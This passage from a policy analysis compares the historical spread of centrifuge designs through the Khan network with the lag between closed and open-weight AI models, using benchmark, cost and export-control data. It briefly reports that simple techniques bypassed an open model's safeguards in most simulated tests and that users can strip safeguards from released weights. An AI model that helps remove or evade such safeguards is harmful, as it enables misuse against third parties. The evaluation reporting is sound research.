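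The University of Maryland research centre CISSM (2023) reviewed dual-use controls during and after the Cold War and concluded that their success depended on four things: the state of world politics, the nature of the technology, how far it had already spread, and the interests of the people and governments involved. For centrifuges, at least three of these changed between Pakistan's first purchases and Resolution 1540. With so few programmes to compare, nobody can say how many more the controls prevented.

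Jenkins reports that Kemp wants to keep controls because they make a state develop its own centrifuge and solve the problems itself. They also make it harder to obtain high-performance centrifuges, which allow a plant to use fewer machines and so be easier to hide. Nextgov adds that Kemp considers controls useful against routes to a bomb that do not involve centrifuges. He objects to relying on them as the main defence.

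Controls may also have exposed programmes by driving buyers to traders whom intelligence agencies were watching. The table combines dates from Kemp's chapter and his 2025 lecture.

| Programme | Approximate time undetected | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 34 years from its first plant | Russia told the United States after the Soviet collapse |
| China | 21 years | An informant's report in the 1970s, which analysts could not confirm for years |
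| North Korea | 26 years | It showed its plant to visitors in 2010 |
| Libya | 16 years | Surveillance of the Khan network |
| Iran | 6 years at most | Surveillance of people also involved with Pakistan |
| Iraq | About 4 years | Iraq disclosed it after the 1991 war |

The North Korean figure overstates how long the programme went undetected, since the United States accused the country of having an enrichment programme in 2002, about 18 years after Kemp's starting date. Libya's programme went undetected for 16 years, so watching the traders did not guarantee finding their customers quickly. Even so, the Soviet Union and China, which built their centrifuges without Khan, escaped detection for longer than any of his customers did. Kemp therefore sees a risk in closing down the black market completely. Khan sold his customers a difficult machine, and his dealings led investigators to them. A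 government that cannot find another Khan might choose a simpler design, make it at home and attract much less attention.

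## How long each step took, set against the forecasts of 1960 and 1964

In 1960, sixteen years before Khan set up his laboratory in Pakistan, American engineers estimated how long other countries would need to get a bomb by building centrifuges. They revised the estimate in 1964. We can now check both estimates against what happened in Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### An estimate made in eleven days

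The AEC first asked Union Carbide for the estimate on 15 February 1960, and the company issued its report on 26 February. In *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons*, Levin, Hatch and Von Halle (1960) sorted countries into three classes. Class X countries, such as West Germany and Sweden, had advanced industry. Class Y countries, such as Brazil and Israel, had technical skill but limited industry. Class Z countries, such as Egypt and Cuba, had little of either. The engineers thought a class X country would need about 5 years to produce its first weapon, a class Y country 6.5, a class Z country 8 and the United States 4.

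The engineers estimated from American experience that the United States would need three years to build a centrifuge plant that could make 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, which they considered enough for at least one bomb. They lengthened this to 3.9, 5.4 and 7.2 years for the three classes of country, and their table adds about one more year to reach the first weapon. They took the multipliers from an index that compared each country's steel and electricity consumption, in total and per head, with the American figures. They had matched the index against the time, cost and labour that industrial projects had required in countries with usable records.

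Such an index does not measure how well a government runs a research programme. The company told the AEC that it had no time for a thorough investigation and claimed "no special qualifications" for converting American requirements into foreign ones.

The estimate also assumed that the centrifuge already existed, and that a country without one would buy a prototype, which class X and Y countries would then copy. Most of the 5, 6.5 or 8 years would therefore go into building a plant and getting large numbers of machines to work together. The assumption was reasonable in February 1960, when centrifuges were still on sale.

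The engineers thought a class Z country would probably have to buy finished centrifuges and nearly all the other equipment, and hire foreign advisers to help build and run the plant. Construction would cost about $62 million and employ 1,800 people at its peak, 93 of them technical staff. The estimate was eight years for a country with all this help. Levin and colleagues gave no figure for a country without it.

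### The revision of 1964

Four years later the company made a new forecast using the results of its own experiments. The published copy of *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964) has the table of years blacked out, but the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) gave the figures in a summary it sent to the White House.

| Class | Examples in the 1965 summary | 1960 estimate | 1964, with knowledge of American work | 1964, without it |
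|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | West Germany, Sweden, Japan, the Netherlands, Italy | 5 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| Y | Brazil, Israel, India, Yugoslavia | 6.5 years | 7 years | 12 years |
| Z | Egypt, Peru, Pakistan | 8 years | 9 years | Probably could not do it |

The National Security Archive gives 9 years for class Y without American knowledge, but the summary itself says about 12.

The engineers' estimates barely changed between 1960 and 1964 if the 1960 figures are compared with the 1964 figures for countries with American knowledge. That is the right comparison because the 1960 figures assumed that a country could buy a prototype. The rise from 5 years to 8 for industrial countries therefore doesn't show that the engineers had become much less worried about them. The last column was new, and the engineers needed it because the European governments had agreed late in 1960 to keep their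 centrifuge work secret.

The engineers expected secrecy to delay an industrial country by three years and an intermediate one by five, which is the difference between the last two columns. They thought a class Z country would probably never develop a centrifuge without the details of someone else's.

Even a country with blueprints would have to learn to make, connect and run the centrifuges. For the model that the United States could already build, the 1964 study estimates that building the plant would take the three classes of country 2.6, 3.6 and 4.8 years. A class Z country would therefore spend the rest of its nine years, over four, learning the technology and producing its first batch of material.

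### Fifteen people and fifteen months

Between the two studies, Union Carbide built centrifuges itself. AEC staff had considered a $2-million-a-year programme. The AEC's production division wanted a smaller project, mainly to learn how centrifuges behave together in a cascade, and the commission apparently approved something close to that. The team of at most 15 people had its cascade running at 80% efficiency within 15 months, according to Kemp's account, quoted by the National Security Archive. By late 1965 the AEC had an experimental cascade of 35 newer machines.

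Given this result, the three years that the engineers allowed for secrecy seem rather long. Union Carbide had unusual advantages, but the unaided programmes in Kemp's study also took only about two years to develop a basic centrifuge.

A weapons plant is a much larger project than a small cascade. The 1964 study expected a class X country to employ 860 people at the peak of construction and 309 to operate the finished plant. A team of 15 could show in 15 months that the technology worked, which is consistent with a forecast of five years for the whole project.

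### Four intervals

The centrifuge spread in four steps: from invention to leak, from drawings to a working machine, from one machine to a cascade, and from a cascade to a plant.

The time from invention to leak depends on the starting point. Khan left the Netherlands 41 years after Beams first separated isotopes in a centrifuge, 19 years after Zippe left the Soviet Union and 15 years after the European secrecy agreement. These figures don't show how long Urenco kept its own designs secret. Khan was translating documents on the German G-2 centrifuge in the autumn of 1974, about three years after Urenco was founded. The basic ideas had been public for much longer. Zippe patented his short centrifuge after a conference in 1957, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*.

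The other three intervals begin when a country receives a design, so each recipient has its own.

| | Pakistan | Iran | Libya | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Khan leaves the Netherlands, December 1975 | First drawings, 1987 | First drawings, by January 1991 | First reported orders for parts, 1997 |
| Drawings to a working machine | 2.3 years | About 12 years | Almost 10 years | Unknown |
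| Machine to a cascade | 1 to 3 years | About 7 years | Unfinished after 3 years | Unknown |
| Cascade to a plant | Roughly 3 to 8 years | 1.6 years | Never reached | Unknown |
| Whole period | Roughly 8 to 11 years | Almost 21 years | Stopped after 13 years | 6 to 13 years, to a large cascade |

The last stage ends with a different milestone in each country. For Pakistan it ends in the mid-1980s, when the country had enough HEU for one weapon. Iran is not known to have made weapons-grade uranium, so its last stage ends in November 2007, when it had fed UF6 into 2,952 centrifuges at Natanz.

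Pakistan and Iran were slow at different stages. Pakistan was quick to get a machine working but slow to make enough material for a bomb. Iran was slow to reach its first tests with UF6, which Wood and colleagues (Physics Today, 2008) date to 1999. It took seven years to go from a machine to a cascade, though it had suspended enrichment for diplomatic reasons for more than two of those years. But it needed only 19 months to go from one cascade to 18. A country that is slow at one stage will not necessarily be slow at the next, and a single figure for the whole period hides these differences.

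Libya's ten years are also misleading, because the machine that finally worked had arrived already assembled, about three years before the test.

The plants differed in size too. The plant in the 1960 forecast had 2,400 centrifuges of 3.6 SWU a year each, or about 8,600 SWU a year. Iran's machines of 2007 would have had only a third of that capacity even if each had produced 1 SWU a year. The plant North Korea showed Hecker in 2010 came much closer, with a stated capacity of 8,000 SWU a year.

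### Where "three decades" comes from

People often say that Khan's centrifuges took three decades to spread, which is accurate for the chain as a whole. Khan left the Netherlands in December 1975, and Iran's first full cascade enriched uranium in April 2006, just over 30 years later.

For about 11 of those 30 years, Iran had no drawings and was not trying to copy the machine. It then took 19 years to get from drawings to a cascade. Pakistan took 3 to 5 years to do the same, so a figure of 30 years would be at least six times too long for Pakistan.

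It took the first 11 years for a seller and a buyer to find each other. Pakistan had little reason to sell while it was still building its own plant, and Iran had not yet given up on legal suppliers. Engineering difficulty explains hardly any of that delay. If Khan had found a customer when he first looked for one, in January 1984, the chain could have been about three years shorter without anyone getting better at building centrifuges.

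The recipients' delays overlapped, so adding them up would also be a mistake. In the late 1990s, Iran, Libya and probably North Korea were all working on centrifuges at once.

### What four cases can support

The best-documented milestone is the first working cascade. Pakistan reached it 3 to 5 years after getting the designs, North Korea after 6 to 13 and Iran after 19. Libya had not reached it when its government gave up after 13 years. Had Libya continued, it might have succeeded a few years later or never.

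The average can't be calculated without knowing how long Libya would have taken, but the median can be estimated because, with four countries, it is midway between the second and third fastest. North Korea is second, at 6 to 13 years. The third is either Iran, at 19 years, or Libya, if it would have taken between 13 and 19. The median is therefore between about 9.5 and 16 years. Leaving Libya out because it never finished would lower the median to North Korea's 6 to 13 years, making the technology look easier only because the sample excluded a struggling programme.

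These figures are also not fully independent. All four countries worked from designs that came through Khan, and Iran received parts that Libya had ordered, so one poor batch could have delayed both. Figures from four countries with different suppliers would have been better evidence of how hard centrifuges are to copy.

According to Physics Today, Iraq turned Khan down because it feared a sting operation, so the table leaves out its programme. Libya also refused an offer, in 1984. Counting from that offer, it went almost 20 years without a cascade, but for much of that time it had chosen not to buy. The table also leaves out any customer that nobody has discovered. Such a customer could have succeeded or failed quickly, and there is no way to correct for either.

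Even the known dates are uncertain. Perkovich (2006), in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?*, says that only a few people in Pakistan know the detailed story of its programme, and that many of them are dead. The starting date for North Korea's range comes from a single unnamed official.

The biggest difficulty is that calendar years are a poor measure of effort. By its own account, Iran put only about 18 person-years into the project in its first six years. The 1964 study estimated that building a plant in a class Z country would take about 1,750 person-years. Most of that would be construction labour, so the two figures measure different things, but an effort on Iran's scale could not have finished in nine years. If Iran had put 50 engineers on the centrifuge in 1987, the delay in the table might be much shorter, even with the same design and supplier.

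The four cases therefore support only a rough range. A state that obtained this design could take from 3 to 19 years to get a cascade working, and some might never manage it. Four cases are far too few to estimate how likely each outcome was.

### Which forecasts held

Pakistan is the best test of the forecasts, because the 1965 summary listed it as a class Z country ten years before Khan returned there. The engineers thought such a country, given blueprints and outside help, would need about nine years to make enough material for a weapon. Pakistan took roughly 8 to 11 years.

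The forecast described a country that would buy finished centrifuges, but Pakistan made its own from imported parts and materials. As forecast, it did have outside help. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) describes Pakistan's nuclear programmes as heavily dependent on foreign supply, and China provided UF6. The forecast was good, but its method relied on steel and electricity consumption, and one success could be partly luck.

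Libya tried to buy everything, which was closer to the route in the forecast, but it failed. The engineers had assumed that suppliers could deliver everything a class Z country needed, but Khan's network never sent rotors for Libya's main order. The engineers had also treated UF6 production, which Libya never managed, as a minor part of the job, at $1.8 million of the $62 million total.

The forecast was also wrong for Iran. In 1996, nine years after its first drawings, Iran still had no reliable centrifuge. It says it began to expand the project in 1997, and it took nine years from then just to get a first cascade working. The forecast could be right for North Korea, but a range of 6 to 13 years is too wide to test it well.

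The figures for richer countries remain untested. Most of the class X countries that developed centrifuges used them to make reactor fuel. India and Israel, both in class Y, made their first weapons with plutonium. This fits the prediction in the 1964 study that a class Y country seeking a small secret arsenal would prefer plutonium because the method was better known.

The prediction that class Z countries would need outside help was largely right. All four recipients had help at the start, although Kemp thinks that Pakistan and Iran would almost certainly have succeeded without it. The engineers said less about what would happen afterwards. They classified each country by its industry at the time, which could later grow. Iran was making its own centrifuges by 2007, and North Korea must have made thousands of its own.

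The forecasts were wrong about which centrifuge countries would use. The 1964 study included Zippe's original machine only for comparison, because a plant using it would cost a class X country about $107 million, against $31 million for the newer American model. The engineers doubted that anyone would try to build one. But most of the countries in Kemp's study began with small, simple machines, and a government that wants a bomb may accept an inefficient plant.

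Both studies estimated how long a determined country would need once it started, and neither predicted when any country would start. The press paid less attention to this distinction. Time's *Atoms at Retail* warned that "Mao, Castro, Nasser or whoever" might soon have a bomb, and quoted Senator Albert Gore as saying that the centrifuge had brought weapons material within reach of many nations. Eight years after the first forecast, no class Z country had built a centrifuge plant, and Pakistan did not begin enrichment work until 1974.

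Expert opinion later moved far in the other direction. Jeffrey Lewis said in a talk at the Wilson Center that until the mid-1990s most Western experts had considered centrifuges too complex for such countries, and that this was why the programmes linked to Khan went undetected for so long. Few of those experts could have read Union Carbide's reports, which were still secret.

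## How fast withheld AI capability spreads

Countries that had Khan's centrifuge designs took 3 to 19 years to get a first cascade working, if they managed it at all. The best AI models that anyone can download are roughly two to ten months behind the best that companies sell, depending on who measures the gap and which tests they use.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the most capable models. They keep the weights (the trained parameters) on their own computers and sell access over the internet, so their leading models are closed. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights, and anyone with enough chips can then run and alter the model. For a score S on some test, the diffusion lag is

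L(S) = t_open(S) − t_closed(S)

where each t is the date on which a model of that kind first scored S or higher. The release of an open-weight model is a sensible end point because nobody can restrict access after that. The starting point is less certain. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, and notes that developers may have reached the same score earlier with private models. Most published lags therefore leave out the time a company kept a model to itself.

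### The newest estimates

On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka compared models using an index of general ability from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

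The lag of open-weight models is shortest on the day one is released, and grows by a day every day until the next release. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent leading closed model that was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule favours open-weight models, because it counts one as level with a closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. If the open-weight model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag rises to six months. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

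The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In May 2026 CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. Eight months can be a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds were about 14 times as high, and it would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

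Other estimates cover narrower skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index, and Epoch's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time. It puts the lag at 4.4 months, which means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

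| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
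| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2 months |

It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure for cyber had been six to ten months through most of 2025, but Epoch's general figure rose slightly. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a company blog post covering 18 measures, finds that the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags grew moderately.

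China had not caught up with the U.S. when Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, although the release led Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute to write that it had, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind at release, and in joint cyber tests by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) it performed significantly below the newest closed models.

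### One model, five lags

The choice of test can matter more than the choice of model, as with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Z.ai described the model's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), but CAISI found that it matched an older model, GPT-5.2, overall. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used another Artificial Analysis index and got a result between these two. AISI got two more results from its cyber tests.

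| Test | Closed model GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim for coding | Opus 4.7 or better | 2 months at most |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall measure | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Some of this variation reflects real differences between skills. In AISI's simulated attacks, which require dozens of steps in order, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled.

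Open models look closer to the best closed models on public benchmarks than on private ones, partly because developers can train on public tests. They can train a model on similar questions, or the training data may include the questions themselves. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI has never published, they scored 42% and 60%. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern in 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones.

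Tests that have become too easy also hide the gap. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argues in Interconnects that an average can also hide one very different result.

Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, so a tester who left it out would have reported a longer lag.

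The private tests deserve more weight, since someone who misuses a model will be working on problems that no developer trained it for. They suggest that general ability took more than half a year to reach open-weight models, not two or three months. Nobody has published a comparable private-test lag for the models of late 2026, however. Even a fair score can overstate how useful a model is. DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind by Raschka's measure, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are good enough for such work.

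### Amazon's coding comparison

Amazon tested Ergo on coding tasks drawn from its own businesses and kept out of the model's training data. Ergo passed 65.4% of them at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85.3%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). For a customer who also pays for failed tasks, Ergo cost about an eighth as much as Opus 5.5 per task passed, before counting the time someone spends finding and redoing the failures.

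In the full table from Amazon (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, by 77.9% to 71.3%, but lost on Amazon's private tasks by 58.6% to 85.3%. Anyone who looked only at the public benchmark would conclude that the lag had vanished.

Amazon wrote the test and sells Ergo, which is reason for some caution about Ergo's lead over other open-weight models. The comparison with closed models is more believable because it is unfavourable to Amazon. Ergo did beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, at 55.3%. But Ergo passed only 20.5% of Amazon's longest tasks, against 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.2.

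### A capability that Anthropic held back

These lags mainly concern models that companies were willing to sell. Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of withheld capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) without human help. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

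About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from making its rival look reckless. But CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Barry's lag of six to seven months is close to Anthropic's five.

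The withheld capability thus spread about as quickly as ones that companies sold openly. This is only one case, however, and other factors complicate it. AISI ranks both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI began selling the same month, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. Rivals could therefore study a model of similar strength without access to Mythos. In addition, GLM-5.3 builds the same kind of exploits as Mythos but may not be as good at it.

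### Independent development

Competent rivals can often reach a capability on their own. Z.ai was founded in 2019, and researchers connected with it released the first GLM model in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives this long experience as the simplest explanation for the company's recent success. Z.ai also had money, with a market value of about $65 billion by July 2026. A developer like this can follow the leaders without a leak, and export controls on finished models would not stop it.

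### Published methods

Google researchers described the transformer, the basic design behind today's language models, in a public paper in 2017, and later developers built on it. Sometimes a rival learns enough just from seeing that an idea works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing the training method. Secrecy preserved OpenAI's lead for about four months. DeepSeek-R1 reached a similar score 130 days after o1-preview's release, and its developer published the weights and a method that anyone could read.

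Open-weight developers do not publish everything either. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights and pays only for access. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

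People disagree about how much distillation shortens the lag. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and guesses that it is about six months behind. He thinks its developer, Moonshot, is closer to the frontier in post-training, which shapes how a model answers, than in pre-training, where the model learns from vast amounts of text, and distillation would produce that pattern. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is weaker on cyber tests than on general ones. Closed models often refuse dangerous requests, so their answers contain fewer examples of hacking to learn from.

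If this is right, distillation spreads what a company sells much faster than what it withholds, because distilling a model requires querying it. GLM-5.3 is some evidence against this, because it had strong cyber skills only a few months after the leading closed models did, though nobody outside Z.ai knows exactly how the company trained it.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole capability at once, and the lag falls to the time it takes to set up the chips. The files are large but portable. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, less than six times the volume of files that the Swiss government destroyed in the Tinner case.

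In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and someone posted a copy online about a week later. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. They judged that no developer could yet withstand a determined effort by the most capable states. A thief can also take designs, much as Khan did with centrifuges. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres.

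All of the lags measured above can be explained without theft. But a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet, and theft would not show up in these comparisons unless the thief released a model.

### Released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them within hours. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it from a public website and running it on its own servers, and anyone with similar hardware could do the same. AISI points out that the developer can then no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards.

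Licences limit only the people who obey them. Ergo's licence includes an acceptable use policy and requires companies with large revenues to get a separate agreement before they sell access to the model. Hardware is a more practical limit, because the largest models need many expensive chips, but this limit does not last long for any given level of ability. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

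### Falling cost

Even without leaks or releases, a capability spreads as it becomes cheaper, because more people can afford to build or run it. Suppose it costs C0 today and the cost falls by a factor of k each year. After t years it costs C0/kᵗ. Setting this equal to C1, the amount that a new developer or user can afford, gives

t = ln(C0/C1) / ln k

A hundredfold fall takes ln 100 / ln k years, which is about 4.2 years if k is 3 and 2 years if k is 10.

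Measured rates of spread vary widely. Epoch has estimated the computation used to train some models, and AISI has compared the prices of running models with similar cyber ability. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from those figures and the models' release dates.

| Comparison | What fell, and by how much | Time between releases | k | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
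| GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3 | Training computation, 6.4 times | 21 months | 2.8 | 4.4 years |
| GPT-5 to Kimi K2.5 | Training computation, 11 times | 6 months | About 170 | 0.9 years |
| Opus 4.5 to GLM-5.2 | Price of a simulated attack, 1.8 times | 7 months | 3.0 | 4.2 years |
| Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2 | Price per cyber task, 2.5 times | 4 months | 13 | 1.8 years |
| Opus 4.5 to DeepSeek V4-Pro | Price per cyber task, 45 times | 5 months | Nearly 10,000 | 0.5 years |

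The extreme values of k are not believable as yearly rates. Each compares an expensive developer with a cheap one over a few months, and the formula treats the difference as a continuing trend. The price of a simulated attack was about the same for Opus 4.6 as for Opus 4.5, so Anthropic's prices were hardly falling. Epoch also calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.

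The first row is the most useful because it covers the longest period. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-4, so the computation needed to match GPT-4 had probably fallen by more than a factor of 6.4. Chips also became cheaper, so the cost of training fell faster than the computation required. A k of about 3 is therefore a cautious estimate for training. It implies that a model costing $100 million to train would cost $1 million to reproduce about four years later. The lags in test scores are much shorter because rivals like Moonshot and Z.ai can already afford a large training run and do not have to wait for costs to fall a hundredfold. Falling costs matter more for small companies, criminal groups and individuals.

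### Chip export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the main supplier, then designed a chip called the H800 that complied with the rules. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it trained V3 on 2,048 of them. The United States restricted the H800 too in October 2023.

Chinese developers seem to train with less computation. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 14 months earlier, took more than three times as many, and GPT-5 perhaps seven times as many. Mowshowitz's judgement that Moonshot is furthest behind in pre-training also supports this, since pre-training uses a great deal of computation.

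But chips cannot be the whole explanation, because access to them is not enough to catch up. OpenAI had no trouble buying chips, yet it trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, with about half as much computation as DeepSeek V4-Pro. Amazon designs its own chips, yet its model Ergo was about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. France's Mistral is not under American chip controls, but its Large 4 scored 39.4% on Amazon's private coding test, below both Kimi and GLM-5.3. These companies differ in money, staff and aims, so they are a poor guide to how Chinese companies would do without the controls.

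Epoch's series doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison either, because it begins in January 2023, three months after the controls did. We therefore don't know what the lag would have been without them. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, perhaps by a few months. They may have a larger effect on how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run, which test scores do not measure.

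### Chip smuggling

Smuggling has weakened the controls. Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, about 68 times the number DeepSeek reported using to train V3. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

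Grunewald and Fist's range is wide because outsiders know so little. We can't tell from even the middle estimate how much smuggling shortened the lag, because the chips may have gone to many buyers, some of whom only run existing models. The US government has also loosened the controls itself. On the day prosecutors announced the smuggling case, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200, one of the chip types involved, to approved customers in China.

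### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

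Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft. If the final rules did keep China's best models inside the country, the lag would grow for everyone except Chinese developers. Without Kimi and other Chinese models, the best open-weight model on 3 December would probably have been Ergo, and the lag on Raschka's measure would have been 177 days instead of 93.

### Developers' own secrecy

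American companies have become more secretive about their methods. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data and the computation used, citing competition and safety. Over the following two and a half years, open-weight models were on average three months behind on Epoch's index. Secrecy about methods therefore did not produce a long lead, though the lead might have been shorter if OpenAI had published everything.

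Keeping a whole model secret leaves rivals nothing to distil and gives defenders time to prepare, as with Mythos Preview, but it also distorts measurements of how fast capability spreads. Epoch can include only models with enough public test results, and it warns that the leading companies do not always release their best ones. If a company uses a model internally for six months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after that, the published lag is three months, although the capability took nine months to spread.

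## Whether the centrifuge timescale is a fair baseline for AI

Z.ai published a model that could build complete exploits about five months after Anthropic announced one. Iran took 19 years to get from Khan's drawings to a working cascade. People who set such figures side by side usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Centrifuges spread slowly.
2. Physical bottlenecks, such as special steel and enriched uranium, caused the delay.
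3. AI capability has weaker bottlenecks.
4. Governments and companies that withhold an AI capability therefore gain less time.
5. Any arrangement that shares AI's benefits but withholds a dangerous capability is therefore temporary.

The last step of the argument concerns separability, or whether a technology's benefits can be shared without also sharing its dangerous capability. The conclusion is probably right, but the centrifuge record supports it less directly than the argument implies.

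### Strong followers and weak ones

The range of 3 to 19 years comes from countries that used Khan's designs, several of which had little industry or research to build on. The AI lags are those of the leading companies' strongest competitors. Z.ai and Moonshot have money and experienced staff, so they resemble West Germany in 1960 more than Libya in 2000. Their lags are best compared with Kemp's average of 25 months for an unaided programme to develop a basic centrifuge. That is about four times an AI lag of six months, while the popular figure of 30 years is 60 times that lag.

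The atomic bomb also spread quickly between strong states. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a September 1944 memorandum in which Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. After the war, most American officials expected their monopoly to last much longer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and the techniques to exploit poor ore. Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949, four years and one month after the first American test. Spies helped them, as did the official American account of the project, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies.

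Centrifuges spread slowly to Khan's customers, but capable states needed only a few years to get most nuclear technology they seriously wanted. AI still spreads perhaps four to eight times as fast as that.

### Steel, uranium and skill

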